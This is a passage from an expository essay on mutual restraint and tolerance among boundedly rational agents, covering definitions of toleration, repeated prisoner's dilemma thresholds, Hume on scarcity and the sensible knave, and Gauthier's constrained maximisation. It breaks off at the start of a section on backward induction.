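# Mutual restraint and tolerance among bounded rational agents

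## What restraint, tolerance and modesty mean, and the games used to study them

Mutual restraint and mutual tolerance are two ways that agents who interfere with one another can live side by side. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a church, a state or a computer program. Tolerance became a central subject of European political thought during the religious conflicts after the Reformation. The mathematical study of restraint got under way around 1950 as part of game theory, the theory of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both lines of thought bear on whether agents who know they are limited have reason to hold back from one another and put up with one another.

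The hope that limits lead to peace may well be only a hope, because limits also give people reasons to fight. Someone short of food has more cause to grab it than someone with plenty, and someone who cannot tell a friend from an enemy may decide to strike first. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, asked under what conditions cooperation will emerge in a world of egoists with no central authority. Anyone who answers by pointing to limits still has to explain which limit produces cooperation, whose limit it is, and why it favours peace over quickly seizing what others have.

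### Three words and an example of each

Restraint means not taking an advantage that one could take at another's expense. For example, a farmer shows restraint in a dry August if she waters only half her fields because watering them all would leave too little water for the farm downstream.

Tolerance means not interfering with something one judges bad or mistaken, even though one could. For example, a man tolerates his neighbour's trumpet practice if he thinks it is dreadful and the lease would let him stop it, but he leaves it alone.

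Modesty means limiting one's aims or one's confidence. A baker with one good shop who does not want a second is modest in her aims. A driver who feels sure of the turn but still lets his passenger check the map is modest in his confidence.

These can easily occur separately. The farmer can show restraint without tolerance, because she need not disapprove of anything that happens downstream. A hermit could be very modest, because modesty need not involve anyone else. Modesty matters here because it can supply a reason for restraint and tolerance. An agent who wants less has less reason to take things, and an agent who doubts her own judgement has weaker grounds for stopping what she dislikes. But modesty does not always lead to either, since the contented baker may still want the trumpet silenced.

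### When leaving something alone counts as tolerance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* sets three conditions for tolerating something. The agent must judge it negatively, with anything from mild disapproval to disgust. The agent must have the power to negate it, which includes condemning or avoiding it as well as attacking it violently. And the agent must deliberately refrain from using that power.

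Take away any one of these and something else is left. Without the negative judgement there is only indifference: a deaf neighbour does not tolerate the trumpet. Without deliberate choice there may be only weakness of will, as with the man who means to complain every evening and never gets round to it. Without power there is endurance. The encyclopedia's illustration is a pair of Stoic philosophers who gave similar advice about bearing with others. Epictetus grew up as a Roman slave, and a slave's forbearance is not tolerance because he has no choice about it. Marcus Aurelius was emperor and did have one. (He also continued the persecution of Christians, so the virtue had its limits in practice.)

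The power condition, which holds that a party can tolerate only what it has the power to suppress, is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a minority that could not suppress anybody may still be tolerant if it believes it would not use such power. The strict reading rules out tolerance by weak parties, whatever they think, while the looser reading allows it as a disposition that nobody can check until they grow strong. Even the strict reading excludes fewer groups than it seems to, because power comes in degrees. A group that could never drive its rivals out of town can often still boycott them or break their windows, and if it chooses not to, it meets the condition on that smaller scale.

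The same entry distinguishes reasons for objecting to a practice, reasons for accepting it despite the objection, and reasons for rejecting it outright. A tolerant agent still objects to the practice, but her reasons for accepting it outweigh the objection. She stops tolerating it when the reasons for rejecting it are stronger still. She therefore sorts practices into those she agrees with, those she thinks wrong but will tolerate, and those she will not tolerate.

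The two encyclopedias also differ over motive. In the Internet Encyclopedia's account, good reasons for tolerance include respect for other people's autonomy, a desire for reciprocity, and modesty about one's ability to judge. Fear, the profit motive and self-interest count as non-tolerant reasons for holding back. The Stanford entry recognises a "coexistence conception", in which groups of roughly equal power leave each other alone because each does best that way. On the first view, limited agents could not have a selfish reason to be tolerant, by definition. It seems better to use the word for the conduct and ask separately about the reason for it. Calling someone tolerant is then not necessarily praise. A racist who, for strategic reasons, curbs his wish to discriminate counts as tolerant, and as more tolerant the stronger his hatred is. The Stanford entry treats this as a paradox and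 concludes that he needs to lose his racist belief, which tolerance does not cure. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat tolerance as valuable regardless of the motive.

### Bounded rationality

Economic theory long assumed a chooser who has complete information about the options, foresees perfectly what each will lead to, and can do whatever calculation is needed to find the best. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wanted to replace this chooser, and in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) proposed a model for organisms of limited computational ability. In the 1955 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he described the task as finding a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. The name "bounded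 rationality" followed in 1957. In *Rationality, bounded*, Simon (2008) defined it as rational choice that takes into account the chooser's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. A boundedly rational agent can therefore still choose sensibly.

Human memory and computing power are tightly limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports George Miller's 1956 finding that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the number nearer four. It also gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person who has only 140 logically independent beliefs and wants to make sure that they are all consistent. There are 2 to the power of 140 combinations of true and false beliefs to check, about 1.4 tredecillion (a number with 43 digits), and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls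 these combinations pairs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Planning can involve even more possibilities. The philosopher John Pollock calculated that a week of 300 decisions with two options each allows about 10 to the power of 90 plans, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

Researchers disagree about what such limits do to the standard of good choice. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) distinguishes an older view from a newer one. On the older view, there is a correct method in principle, such as working out the value of every option and taking the highest, but limited agents fall back on simpler rules of thumb like satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. On the newer view, there is often no correct method, because real people's preferences and lists of options are too messy for the calculation to be defined.

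The dispute affects how seriously to take tolerance that comes from an agent's limits. If the older view is right, such tolerance may be a stopgap that the agent might have reason to drop after becoming cleverer or better informed. On the newer view, there may be no unlimited version of the agent whose verdict could overrule it. The related principle that "ought implies can" favors the newer view. If Beth cannot lift a ten-ton truck off an injured man, it is not true that she ought to. Likewise, perhaps it is not true that anyone ought to reason in ways that no human can. Philosophers dispute whether the principle applies to beliefs. A mother may be unable to take in the evidence that her son is guilty, but many would still hold that she ought to believe he is.

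Seven limits matter most for restraint and tolerance. Goods may be scarce. An agent's memory may be too short to hold the history of a quarrel or a long plan. Its control may fail, so that it does something it did not intend. Its knowledge may be incomplete, including its knowledge of what is right. It may have few partners to deal with, and it may have too little power to win. Time for bargaining may run out before the parties have settled everything.

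Only some of these are bounds on rationality in Simon's sense, since a perfect reasoner could still run short of water, partners or soldiers. Faulty control is different from both. In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2011) class it as a physical limitation of artificial agents, along with broken parts and poor sensors, and give badly tuned motors and slipping wheels as examples. They distinguish physical limitations from those a designer imposes on purpose to fit a learning problem into the available memory and time.

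### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study restraint mostly through one game, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs that Axelrod made standard are as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who both see this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950, they persuaded two colleagues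 to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and let the other serve the time, to explain the game to psychologists.

Cooperating here is restraint as defined above, because the player gives up 2 points that she could take and so spares the other a loss of 3. If the players instead took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

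A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

A game can lose its equilibria when its players are limited. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances for all three moves. If neither can randomise and each must pick one fixed move, at least one of them will always want to switch, so there is no equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso show that this can happen in more complicated games too, and that learning programs confined to fixed choices may then never settle into stable play against each other. Limits on players therefore do not always have a calming effect.

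### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can go off and catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter has no temptation to desert a faithful partner, because doing so lowers her payoff from 4 to 3. Hunting stag together is therefore an equilibrium, but so is hunting hare apart, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If she believes her partner will hunt stag with probability *q*, hunting stag is worth 4*q* on average, while hunting hare is worth 3 for certain. She should hunt stag only if *q* is at least three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what her partner will do, and treats the chances as even, hunts hare.

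In the stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other will, so a reliable promise is enough to secure cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need a reason to pass up a gain. If the game is played only once, a reliable promise to cooperate doesn't provide that reason, because the other player can get 5 points by defecting.

### Playing again

If the same two players are likely to meet again, each can make her moves depend on what the other did before. To model this, suppose that after every round there is a chance *p* of another, so that no round is certain to be the last. The mathematics is the same if *p* is instead the weight each player puts on future points.

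Two strategies of this kind come up often. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entries from people who had seen the results of the first. In a close repeat some twenty-five years later, it came only fourteenth out of fifty. A strategy's score depends on which strategies it plays against. Grim trigger is harsher than tit-for-tat. It cooperates until the other player defects once, and then it always defects. The mathematician John Nash had already described it in comments on Flood's report, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

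How likely must another round be for that to hold? Suppose both players use grim trigger. If neither ever defects, each can expect

$$3 + 3p + 3p^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-p}$$

A player who defects now gets 5 at once. From then on the other defects every time, the best she can do is to defect as well, and she collects 1 point in every later round, for a total of

$$5 + p + p^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

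Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, and so

$$p \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

A defector gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. When *p* is 0.5, the players can expect one more round on average, so the gain and loss cancel out. When *p* is 0.9, cooperation earns an expected 30 points and defection 14. When *p* is 0.3, defection earns more, about 5.4 points to 4.3. As long as *p* stays the same, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to defect today will have no reason to defect later.

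Milder punishment deters defection only if the game is likely to last longer. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and return to mutual cooperation in the third round. She gets 5 and then 0 in the first two rounds instead of 3 and 3. She gains nothing by defecting this way if *p* is at least two thirds.

Meeting the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any value of *p*, and there are many equilibria in between. The threshold must also be met for each player separately. If one player cares much less about the future or plans to leave soon, that player no longer has a reason to cooperate, and a partner who knows this gains nothing by continuing to cooperate alone.

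### Reasons that lapse and reasons that do not

Suppose the farm downstream controls the road to market and could close it. The upstream farmer then has a self-interested reason to share the water, which works as in the sums above. If she sells her land and will be gone by October, she loses that reason, because there will be no more rounds and closing the road can no longer hurt her. She may also have a moral reason to share, such as that the family downstream needs the water as much as she does. That reason remains in her last week, because it does not depend on what she stands to gain. She may still ignore it, since moral reasons can be weak and people override strong ones too.

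Bringing morality into the game by changing the payoffs can produce cooperation, but only because the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A player who counts the other's points as equal to her own gets 6 points from mutual cooperation and 5 from defecting on a cooperator. If the other defects, she gets 5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she cooperates whatever the other does. But if the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 already include everything each player cares about, including sympathy, the dilemma remains, even though both players may be quite unselfish and merely want different things.

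Tolerance divides in the same way. The Stanford entry on toleration gives the Augsburg Peace of 1555 as an example of the coexistence conception. Such a peace is a modus vivendi, which each side keeps only because it would not currently gain by breaking it. When the balance of power shifts, the stronger group may see no further reason to be tolerant. In the entry's respect conception, the parties still disagree deeply about how to live, but they regard each other as political equals and accept only rules that all of them could equally accept. A shift in power does not remove that reason for tolerance. Many real agents have both kinds of reason at once, and as long as they benefit from peace, their neighbours will find it hard to tell which reason they are acting on.

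## Hume on scarcity and property, and Gauthier on keeping agreements

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people leave one another's possessions alone because goods are scarce and human kindness is limited. He argued for this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and again, with different examples, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By "justice" he meant mainly respecting property and keeping promises, which are forms of restraint. The word usually has a broader meaning now.

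### How rules of property begin

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise*, starts from how poorly equipped humans are to meet their needs. A lion needs a lot of meat but is strong enough to get it, and sheep are weak but need only grass. Humans need food, clothing and shelter, but have very little natural ability to get them. Someone who lives alone is too weak for any large piece of work and never becomes good at one trade, because he has to practise them all. A single failure may ruin him. Living with others makes up for all this, so everyone has a lot to gain from it.

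People's affections are part of the obstacle. Hume did not think that people are thoroughly selfish, and he compared the philosophers who described them that way to tellers of monster stories. He thought that in most people the kind feelings taken together outweigh the selfish ones, but that the kindness goes mostly to family and friends. This can make people almost as hard to live beside as selfishness would, since a man who steals a neighbour's hen to feed his children still deprives the neighbour of it.

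This partiality would do little harm if nobody could gain by taking what others have. Hume distinguished three kinds of goods: the satisfactions of the mind, the advantages of the body, and external possessions. He thought the first were perfectly safe from other people. The advantages of the body can be destroyed but not transferred, so a thug who breaks a pianist's fingers does not gain the ability to play. Possessions can be transferred, and they are scarce. A stolen hen is as useful to the thief as it was to its owner, and there are not enough hens for everyone who wants one.

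Untrained moral feeling does not help much, because it has the same bias. People blame a father who puts a stranger before his own children. Hume therefore looked for the remedy in a convention that each person leaves the others' goods alone as long as they do the same for him. Two men can row a boat together without promising each other anything, and Hume thought that rules of property develop similarly, as people slowly learn how inconvenient it is to break them. He gave language and money as other examples.

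On this account, people restrain their greed out of self-interest. Goodwill towards strangers is too weak to control it, but a greedy person who thinks for a moment can see that he will acquire more in a settled society than in a free-for-all. Hume concluded that the origin of society depends only on how sensible or foolish people are, not on whether human nature is good or wicked. People need little reasoning ability for this, since any parent who wants peace among the children has to arrive at the same rule.

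### Between plenty and desperate shortage

If scarcity makes these rules useful, they should become pointless when it disappears. Hume tested this with a thought experiment in *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry*. Suppose nature gave everyone more than they could want, so that nobody needed to farm or even wear clothes. Nobody would call anything "mine", because anyone who lost a thing could easily pick up another just as good. Air and water are already nearly this abundant, and people mostly leave them in common. Hume added that in some countries, where land is plentiful and water scarce, people have property in water and none in land.

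Abundance of this kind can end. Piper writes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that fresh air and clean water raised no questions of fair distribution before the industrial revolution. People can therefore start to need rules for a good without any change in human nature.

Hume then considered the opposite case, extreme scarcity. He asked whether it is a crime for a shipwreck survivor to grab whatever will save him, no matter who owned it. In a besieged city where people are dying of hunger, nobody will starve out of respect for someone else's property. Property rules exist to give people security and keep society in order. Once a society is about to perish from want, breaking them can't make things worse.

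To illustrate this lower limit, suppose ten people need one loaf each to survive and would like two. With twelve loaves they have less than they want, but restraint is useful because a rule of sharing keeps everyone alive. With six loaves, equal shares keep nobody alive, so each person's best chance is to grab a whole one, and restraint may be fatal.

A hungry city under siege can also ration its bread, which takes a great deal of restraint from anyone strong enough to push to the front. Hume mentioned that governments open private granaries in less urgent shortages, and he asked whether anyone would call it criminal to divide bread equally by force during a famine. His examples show that ordinary property rights give way when the need is great enough, but not that every kind of restraint does.

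Hume imagined changes in people's characters as well as in their supplies. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need fences or contracts. Families come closest to this. Hume noted that groups newly gripped by enthusiasm have often tried holding all goods in common, only to go back to property when selfishness returned. At the other extreme, a decent man who falls among ruffians far from any law may arm himself with whatever sword he can seize. Too few people around him show restraint for his own to protect him or anyone else.

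Most societies lie between these extremes. Nature gives people little for free, but they can produce plenty by working. They favour themselves and their friends, but they can learn that they benefit from dealing fairly. Hume thought that rules of property are useful in these conditions, and that all their moral force comes from that usefulness.

### What Rawls changed

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted much of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) under the heading "the circumstances of justice", the conditions in which justice is both possible and necessary. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, points out that Hume wanted to explain where rules of property come from and why people count it a virtue to obey them, whereas Rawls wanted to know when it makes sense to call the rules themselves just or unjust.

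Rawls divided the circumstances of justice into objective ones, about the world, and subjective ones, about the people in it. The main objective circumstance is Hume's moderate scarcity, in which goods are scarce enough that people need to cooperate, but conditions are mild enough that joint projects can succeed. Piper explains that the question of how to share fairly has no answer when a proportional share would be too little for anyone and nobody can rightly go without.

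Rawls replaced Hume's limited generosity with disagreement about what is good as the subjective circumstance of justice. People have different plans and ideals, so they make conflicting claims on the same institutions even if none of them is selfish. Rawls later traced much of this disagreement to the limits of human judgement. If one unselfish person wants to spend the town's money on a hospital and another wants to spend it on a cathedral, they may be as opposed as two selfish people would be.

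Unselfish people may need rules even when they do agree. Tebble reports an example that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf took from C. D. Broad, in which perfectly selfless shipwreck survivors each leave what little food they have for the others, and all of them starve. They would do better to agree on how to divide it. Hume partly saw this problem. He wrote that in a world of perfect friends, he would be the first to stop a friend whose sacrifice did more harm than good. But two such friends could easily keep offering each other the last piece of bread, because generosity does not give them a way to settle who eats it.

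Critics have also disputed Hume's claim that scarcity makes justice necessary. The philosophers Jonathan Harrison and G. A. Cohen both objected that abundance would not end the need for justice, because people might still be spiteful and need protection from each other. Tebble goes further, concluding that moderate scarcity does not explain the need for justice at all. Even in a land of plenty, one faith may require that its own temple be the only one while another forbids temples altogether, and abundant building materials would not settle the dispute.

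That conclusion seems too strong. The temple case shows that some rules would still be needed without scarcity, but it does not show that scarcity plays no part in explaining the rules people have. Rules about who may eat which loaf, for example, depend on there being too few loaves. Hume was wrong if he meant his explanation to cover all of justice, but it holds for property, which was most of what he discussed.

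Tebble's own explanation starts instead from the limits of knowledge. People's knowledge of their own aims and how to pursue them is scattered among them, and no central planner could collect it all. He argues that people would therefore need rules to coordinate what they do with the products of their cooperation even if they all agreed about what is good. So limited knowledge may give people a reason to have rules of property even if they were unselfish and agreed with one another.

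### Why one person should keep the rules

Scarcity explains why a group does better with rules, but not why a member should keep a rule when breaking it would benefit them. Hume saw that a single just act can be bad for everyone with a stake in it. A good man who returns a large fortune to a miser, or to a bigot bent on stirring up rebellion, has acted justly, but the public is worse off and he may impoverish himself. Hume answered that the benefit comes from the whole system of such acts, and that nobody can keep its good parts and drop the bad ones.

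This is a good argument for having the system, but a thief can accept it and still steal. He may be glad that other people respect property, since otherwise there would be much less to steal. Hume's rowers do not face this problem. If one stops pulling, the boat turns in a circle and he gets nowhere either, so each wants to row as long as the other does, as in the stag hunt. Someone who could take an unguarded purse is in a situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because he benefits from other people's restraint but is still tempted to take the purse.

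Hume thought that people in a small group can easily see that breaking the rules brings disorder, so self-interest is enough to keep them honest. In a tribe or a nation the connection is harder to see, and a person tempted by a present gain often loses sight of it. But he still notices when others act unjustly. He sympathises with their victims and comes to disapprove of injustice in general, including his own. Parents and politicians encourage this disapproval, and concern for reputation strengthens it.

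Hume therefore separated the motive for setting up the rules, which is self-interest, from the source of moral approval, which is sympathy. He admitted that this sympathy shapes what people praise and blame but is too weak to control their passions, so a person may sincerely approve of honesty and still steal.

### Creatures too weak to resist

If people show restraint because they gain from each other's restraint, this gives them no reason to show it to those who can give nothing in return. Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and that they could own nothing. They would keep their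 belongings only as long as we let them. We would gain nothing from rules against taking those belongings, because we could never suffer for taking them.

Hume said that this is plainly how humans stand towards animals, and he applied the same thought to relations among humans. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He said that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery. He thought men acting together were strong enough to keep this up, but that women could commonly break up the alliance by their charm and skill, and so share in men's rights.

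This view offers the least to those who most need protection. A newborn has nothing to trade and cannot threaten anyone. The same is true of some people with very severe disabilities, and of a calf. If justice depends on mutual advantage, it gives a strong person no reason to leave them alone.

Hume replied that humanity would still require the strong to treat the weak kindly. But he also wrote that compassion would be the only check on the strong, and his example of how Europeans behaved shows how badly compassion can fail. Kindness also protects the weak less than a right does, since a man may be gentle with a servant and still feel free to take her savings.

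A defender of Hume could say that his description fits very few human beings, because it covers only creatures incapable of any resistance, however badly provoked. People who look powerless often have friends or grow stronger, and a baby has parents who will defend it. Hume's remark that Europeans were *tempted to imagine* themselves beyond resistance can even be read to mean that they were mistaken. The chance of resistance gives a cautious aggressor some reason to hold back, but it does little to protect an orphan with no one to defend it.

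Self-interest over a whole lifetime gives a somewhat better answer. Everyone was once a baby and most people will become frail, so each person gains by living under rules that protect the helpless. Those rules can cover the orphan too. But a healthy adult has already had the benefit as a child, and may discount old age heavily. The argument also doesn't extend to animals, since no person expects to become one.

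A contractualist can avoid the problem by asking what rules people would accept as equals, without letting the strong bargain from their strength. The weak then have a claim that does not depend on what they can do in return. But that claim rests on a moral commitment to treat them as equals, which Hume's argument from scarcity and self-interest does not supply. If mutual advantage is the only reason for restraint, the objection succeeds, and the permanently powerless must rely on other people's kindness.

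### The sensible knave

Near the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume described a more capable rule-breaker, the "sensible knave". The knave agrees that society could not survive without rules of property, but he notices that a well-chosen dishonest act may make him much richer without noticeably harming society. So he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", and thinks himself wiser than people who are always honest.

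The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when cheating benefits a player. With the usual payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points now. He loses an expected 18 later if his partner finds out and never cooperates again, and nothing if his partner never finds out. On average, he therefore gains by cheating when the chance of discovery is below one in nine. Discovery is certain between two people who see each other's every move, but it may be very unlikely in a large city.

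Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He still replied that honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to make up for it, and that they value their peace of mind. He added that the knave gives up something precious for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when conversation, study, good health and the beauties of nature are free. This is a fair description of why honest people are honest, but it gives somebody who does not share their feelings no reason to be honest, as Hume more or less conceded.

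His other point applies even to a knave with no conscience. Knaves intend to cheat only in moderation and in secret, but then they give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. The knave's policy needs better judgement and self-control than most people have. Suppose he believes the risk of discovery is one in twenty when it is really one in five. In the game above, he expects to gain about 1 point by cheating, but on average he loses 1.6. Someone who knows he makes such mistakes may do better by never looking for exceptions. But this reason for honesty is weaker for people who judge risks well, and it disappears when the theft is obviously safe.

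### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Thomas Hobbes had already dealt with a similar character, the Foole, in *Leviathan* (1651). The Foole asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable to break an agreement. According to Zenzinger's reconstruction in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Hobbes replies that nobody survives for long in a state of war without allies, and that nobody will accept a known agreement-breaker as an ally. Once there is a government, fear of punishment also gives people a reason to keep their agreements.

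The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier found this reply inadequate because it appeals to people's longer-term interests. In his opinion, a person who keeps agreements only to be trusted later "exhibits no real constraint". By that standard, the players who used grim trigger in the repeated game were not constraining themselves either. Relying on government also has costs, and everyone would be better off if they could keep agreements without them. Zenzinger notes that Hobbes could still answer that human beings cannot do this.

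Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever serves his own interests best. A *constrained maximiser* is willing to give up the best result for herself in favour of a fair arrangement that benefits everyone involved. She cooperates only with people she takes to be like herself, and acts as a straightforward maximiser with everyone else. Unlike cooperation in the repeated game, hers does not depend on the prospect of meeting the other person again.

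Gauthier rejected the argument that a straightforward maximiser must do better because defecting is the better choice whatever the other person does. He replied that this treats the other person's behaviour as unrelated to one's own character. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes him as setting two arguments of this kind against each other for transparent people, whose dispositions others can see. Suppose a player gets 1 point for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If everyone is transparent, two constrained maximisers get 2/3 each, while a straightforward maximiser finds nobody to exploit and always gets 1/3.

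Real people are at best what Gauthier called translucent, meaning that others can read them better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she misreads the other and is exploited with probability *x*. In all other cases both sides defect and each get 1/3.

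A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 each time she cooperates successfully, and loses 1/3 each time she is exploited. Her expected payoff is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{rm}{3} - \frac{(1-r)x}{3}$$

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 each time he exploits someone, so he can expect

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2rx}{3}$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, *r* is 1/2, and constrained maximisation pays more when

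$$\frac{m}{6} - \frac{x}{6} > \frac{x}{3}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m > 3x$$

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only if their chance of recognising one another is more than three times their chance of being exploited. For example, if they recognise one another 60% of the time and are exploited 10% of the time, they average about 0.42 points and straightforward maximisers about 0.37. If they are exploited 30% of the time, they average about 0.38 and straightforward maximisers 0.43.

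For any share *r*, the condition is that *m*/*x* must be greater than 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *m* must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 times *x* |
| 25% | 5 times *x* |
| 50% | 3 times *x* |
| 90% | 2.1 times *x* |
| Nearly everyone | 2 times *x* |

Constrained maximisers therefore struggle most when there are few of them, because they rarely meet anyone worth cooperating with and often meet people who want to exploit them. They also need to be choosy about whom they trust. If they trusted everybody, *m* and *x* would both be 1, and exploiters would do better whatever the share of constrained maximisers. The exact figures depend on the payoffs. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the requirement at a share of one half is 2.5 instead of 3.

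The sum treats *r* as fixed, which matters if everybody is choosing what kind of person to be. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still found it defective. He argued that it may apply only to a single chooser who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not to rational people who are all making the same choice.

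The calculation above supports his worry. If everyone else is a straightforward maximiser, a lone constrained maximiser gains nothing and is sometimes exploited. If nearly everyone else is a constrained maximiser and *m* is more than twice *x*, becoming one is the better choice. Both populations are then stable. With the 60% and 10% in the example, the tipping point comes when one fifth of the population are constrained maximisers. Choosing a character is therefore more like the stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier's argument gives people a reason to be constrained maximisers only once enough others already are.

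### Whether the act is rational as well as the disposition

Suppose that enough others are constrained maximisers for it to pay to be one, and that the two players move in turn. Ann cooperates because she can see that Ben is a constrained maximiser. Ben moves next, and they will never meet again. He gets 2/3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. His disposition has already persuaded Ann to cooperate, so why should he act on it?

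MacIntosh (1989) presses this question in *Two Gauthiers?*. Gauthier himself defined rational choice as doing what best satisfies one's present preferences, and Ben's present preferences favour defecting. If Ben can drop his disposition after Ann has moved, it seems rational for him to do so. And if Ann can foresee this, she will not cooperate, as the philosopher Richmond Campbell pointed out.

Gauthier replied by changing what counts as a rational act. He thought it rational to keep an agreement that brings no direct benefit, provided that a person benefits from being *disposed* to keep it. As Darwall (2022) explains his reasoning, people often cannot make useful agreements unless they accept a theory of rationality that tells them to keep such agreements, so they do better with that theory than with one that tells them always to maximise. Gauthier concluded that it is the correct theory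 of rational conduct, and not merely a useful one to believe. If he is right, Ben acts rationally when he cooperates.

MacIntosh answers that the new standard can be turned against Gauthier. Once Ann has moved, Ben would profit most from being a straightforward maximiser. If rational acts are those that come from profitable dispositions, Ben should switch dispositions and then defect. Gauthier can block this conclusion only if Ben's original disposition is permanent. Zenzinger suggests Gauthier might argue that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is also rational to do whatever is needed to put it into effect, including giving up the power to change it. But MacIntosh thinks this shows only that Ben had good reason to give up that power, not that what he does afterward is rational.

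In nuclear deterrence, for example, a government may benefit from being firmly disposed to retaliate, because this deters attack. If an attack comes anyway, retaliation kills millions of people and may no longer benefit anybody. Gauthier held that retaliating could still be rational if it had been rational to adopt the intention. Many people will find that hard to believe, which counts against the general principle that acts are rational when they follow from a good disposition.

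Whether Gauthier's step is justified depends largely on the purpose of a theory of rational choice. If its only purpose is to guide people to better lives, the theory whose followers do best has a strong claim to be correct, and Gauthier's step is natural. If it should identify the best action available at the moment of choice, a disposition's lifetime success does not settle what Ben should do now. MacIntosh seems right that Gauthier cannot keep his original definition, in terms of present preferences, and also call it rational to cooperate against those preferences.

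MacIntosh prefers to say that constrained maximisers have changed what they want. On this view, Ben has come to care about cooperating with people like Ann for its own sake. If this is worth more than 1/3 of a point to him, cooperating best satisfies his preferences, and he does it freely. But then he is no longer constraining himself, and his situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. He also closely resembles Hume's honest man, whose dislike of treachery outweighs any profit. Gauthier adds a selfish reason for *acquiring* such feelings, provided that others can detect them and enough people share them. But this does not give a knave who has failed to acquire them a reason to be honest now.

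The objection is strongest against agents who can change their dispositions at will, which people mostly cannot do. Someone who has kept her word for thirty years may be unable to break it calmly when a good opportunity comes up, and her discomfort may show on her face. A perfectly flexible reasoner would have trouble giving Ann the same assurance, since Ann would know that he would reconsider as soon as she had acted. Being slow to change can therefore make a limited agent a better partner, even if philosophers disagree about whether her final act is rational.

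## Players with limited memory: cooperation in a game with a known end

Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have a reason to cooperate as long as another round may always follow. If they know in advance which round is the last, players with unlimited memory and reasoning ability have no reason to cooperate, even in the first round. Players whose memory is too short to count the rounds may still have a reason to cooperate.

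### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Neither can reward or punish the other after round ten, so each does better by defecting in that round. In round nine, both can foresee that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating brings no later benefit and they defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to round one. Players who follow it get 10 points each, when cooperating in every round would have given them 30 each.

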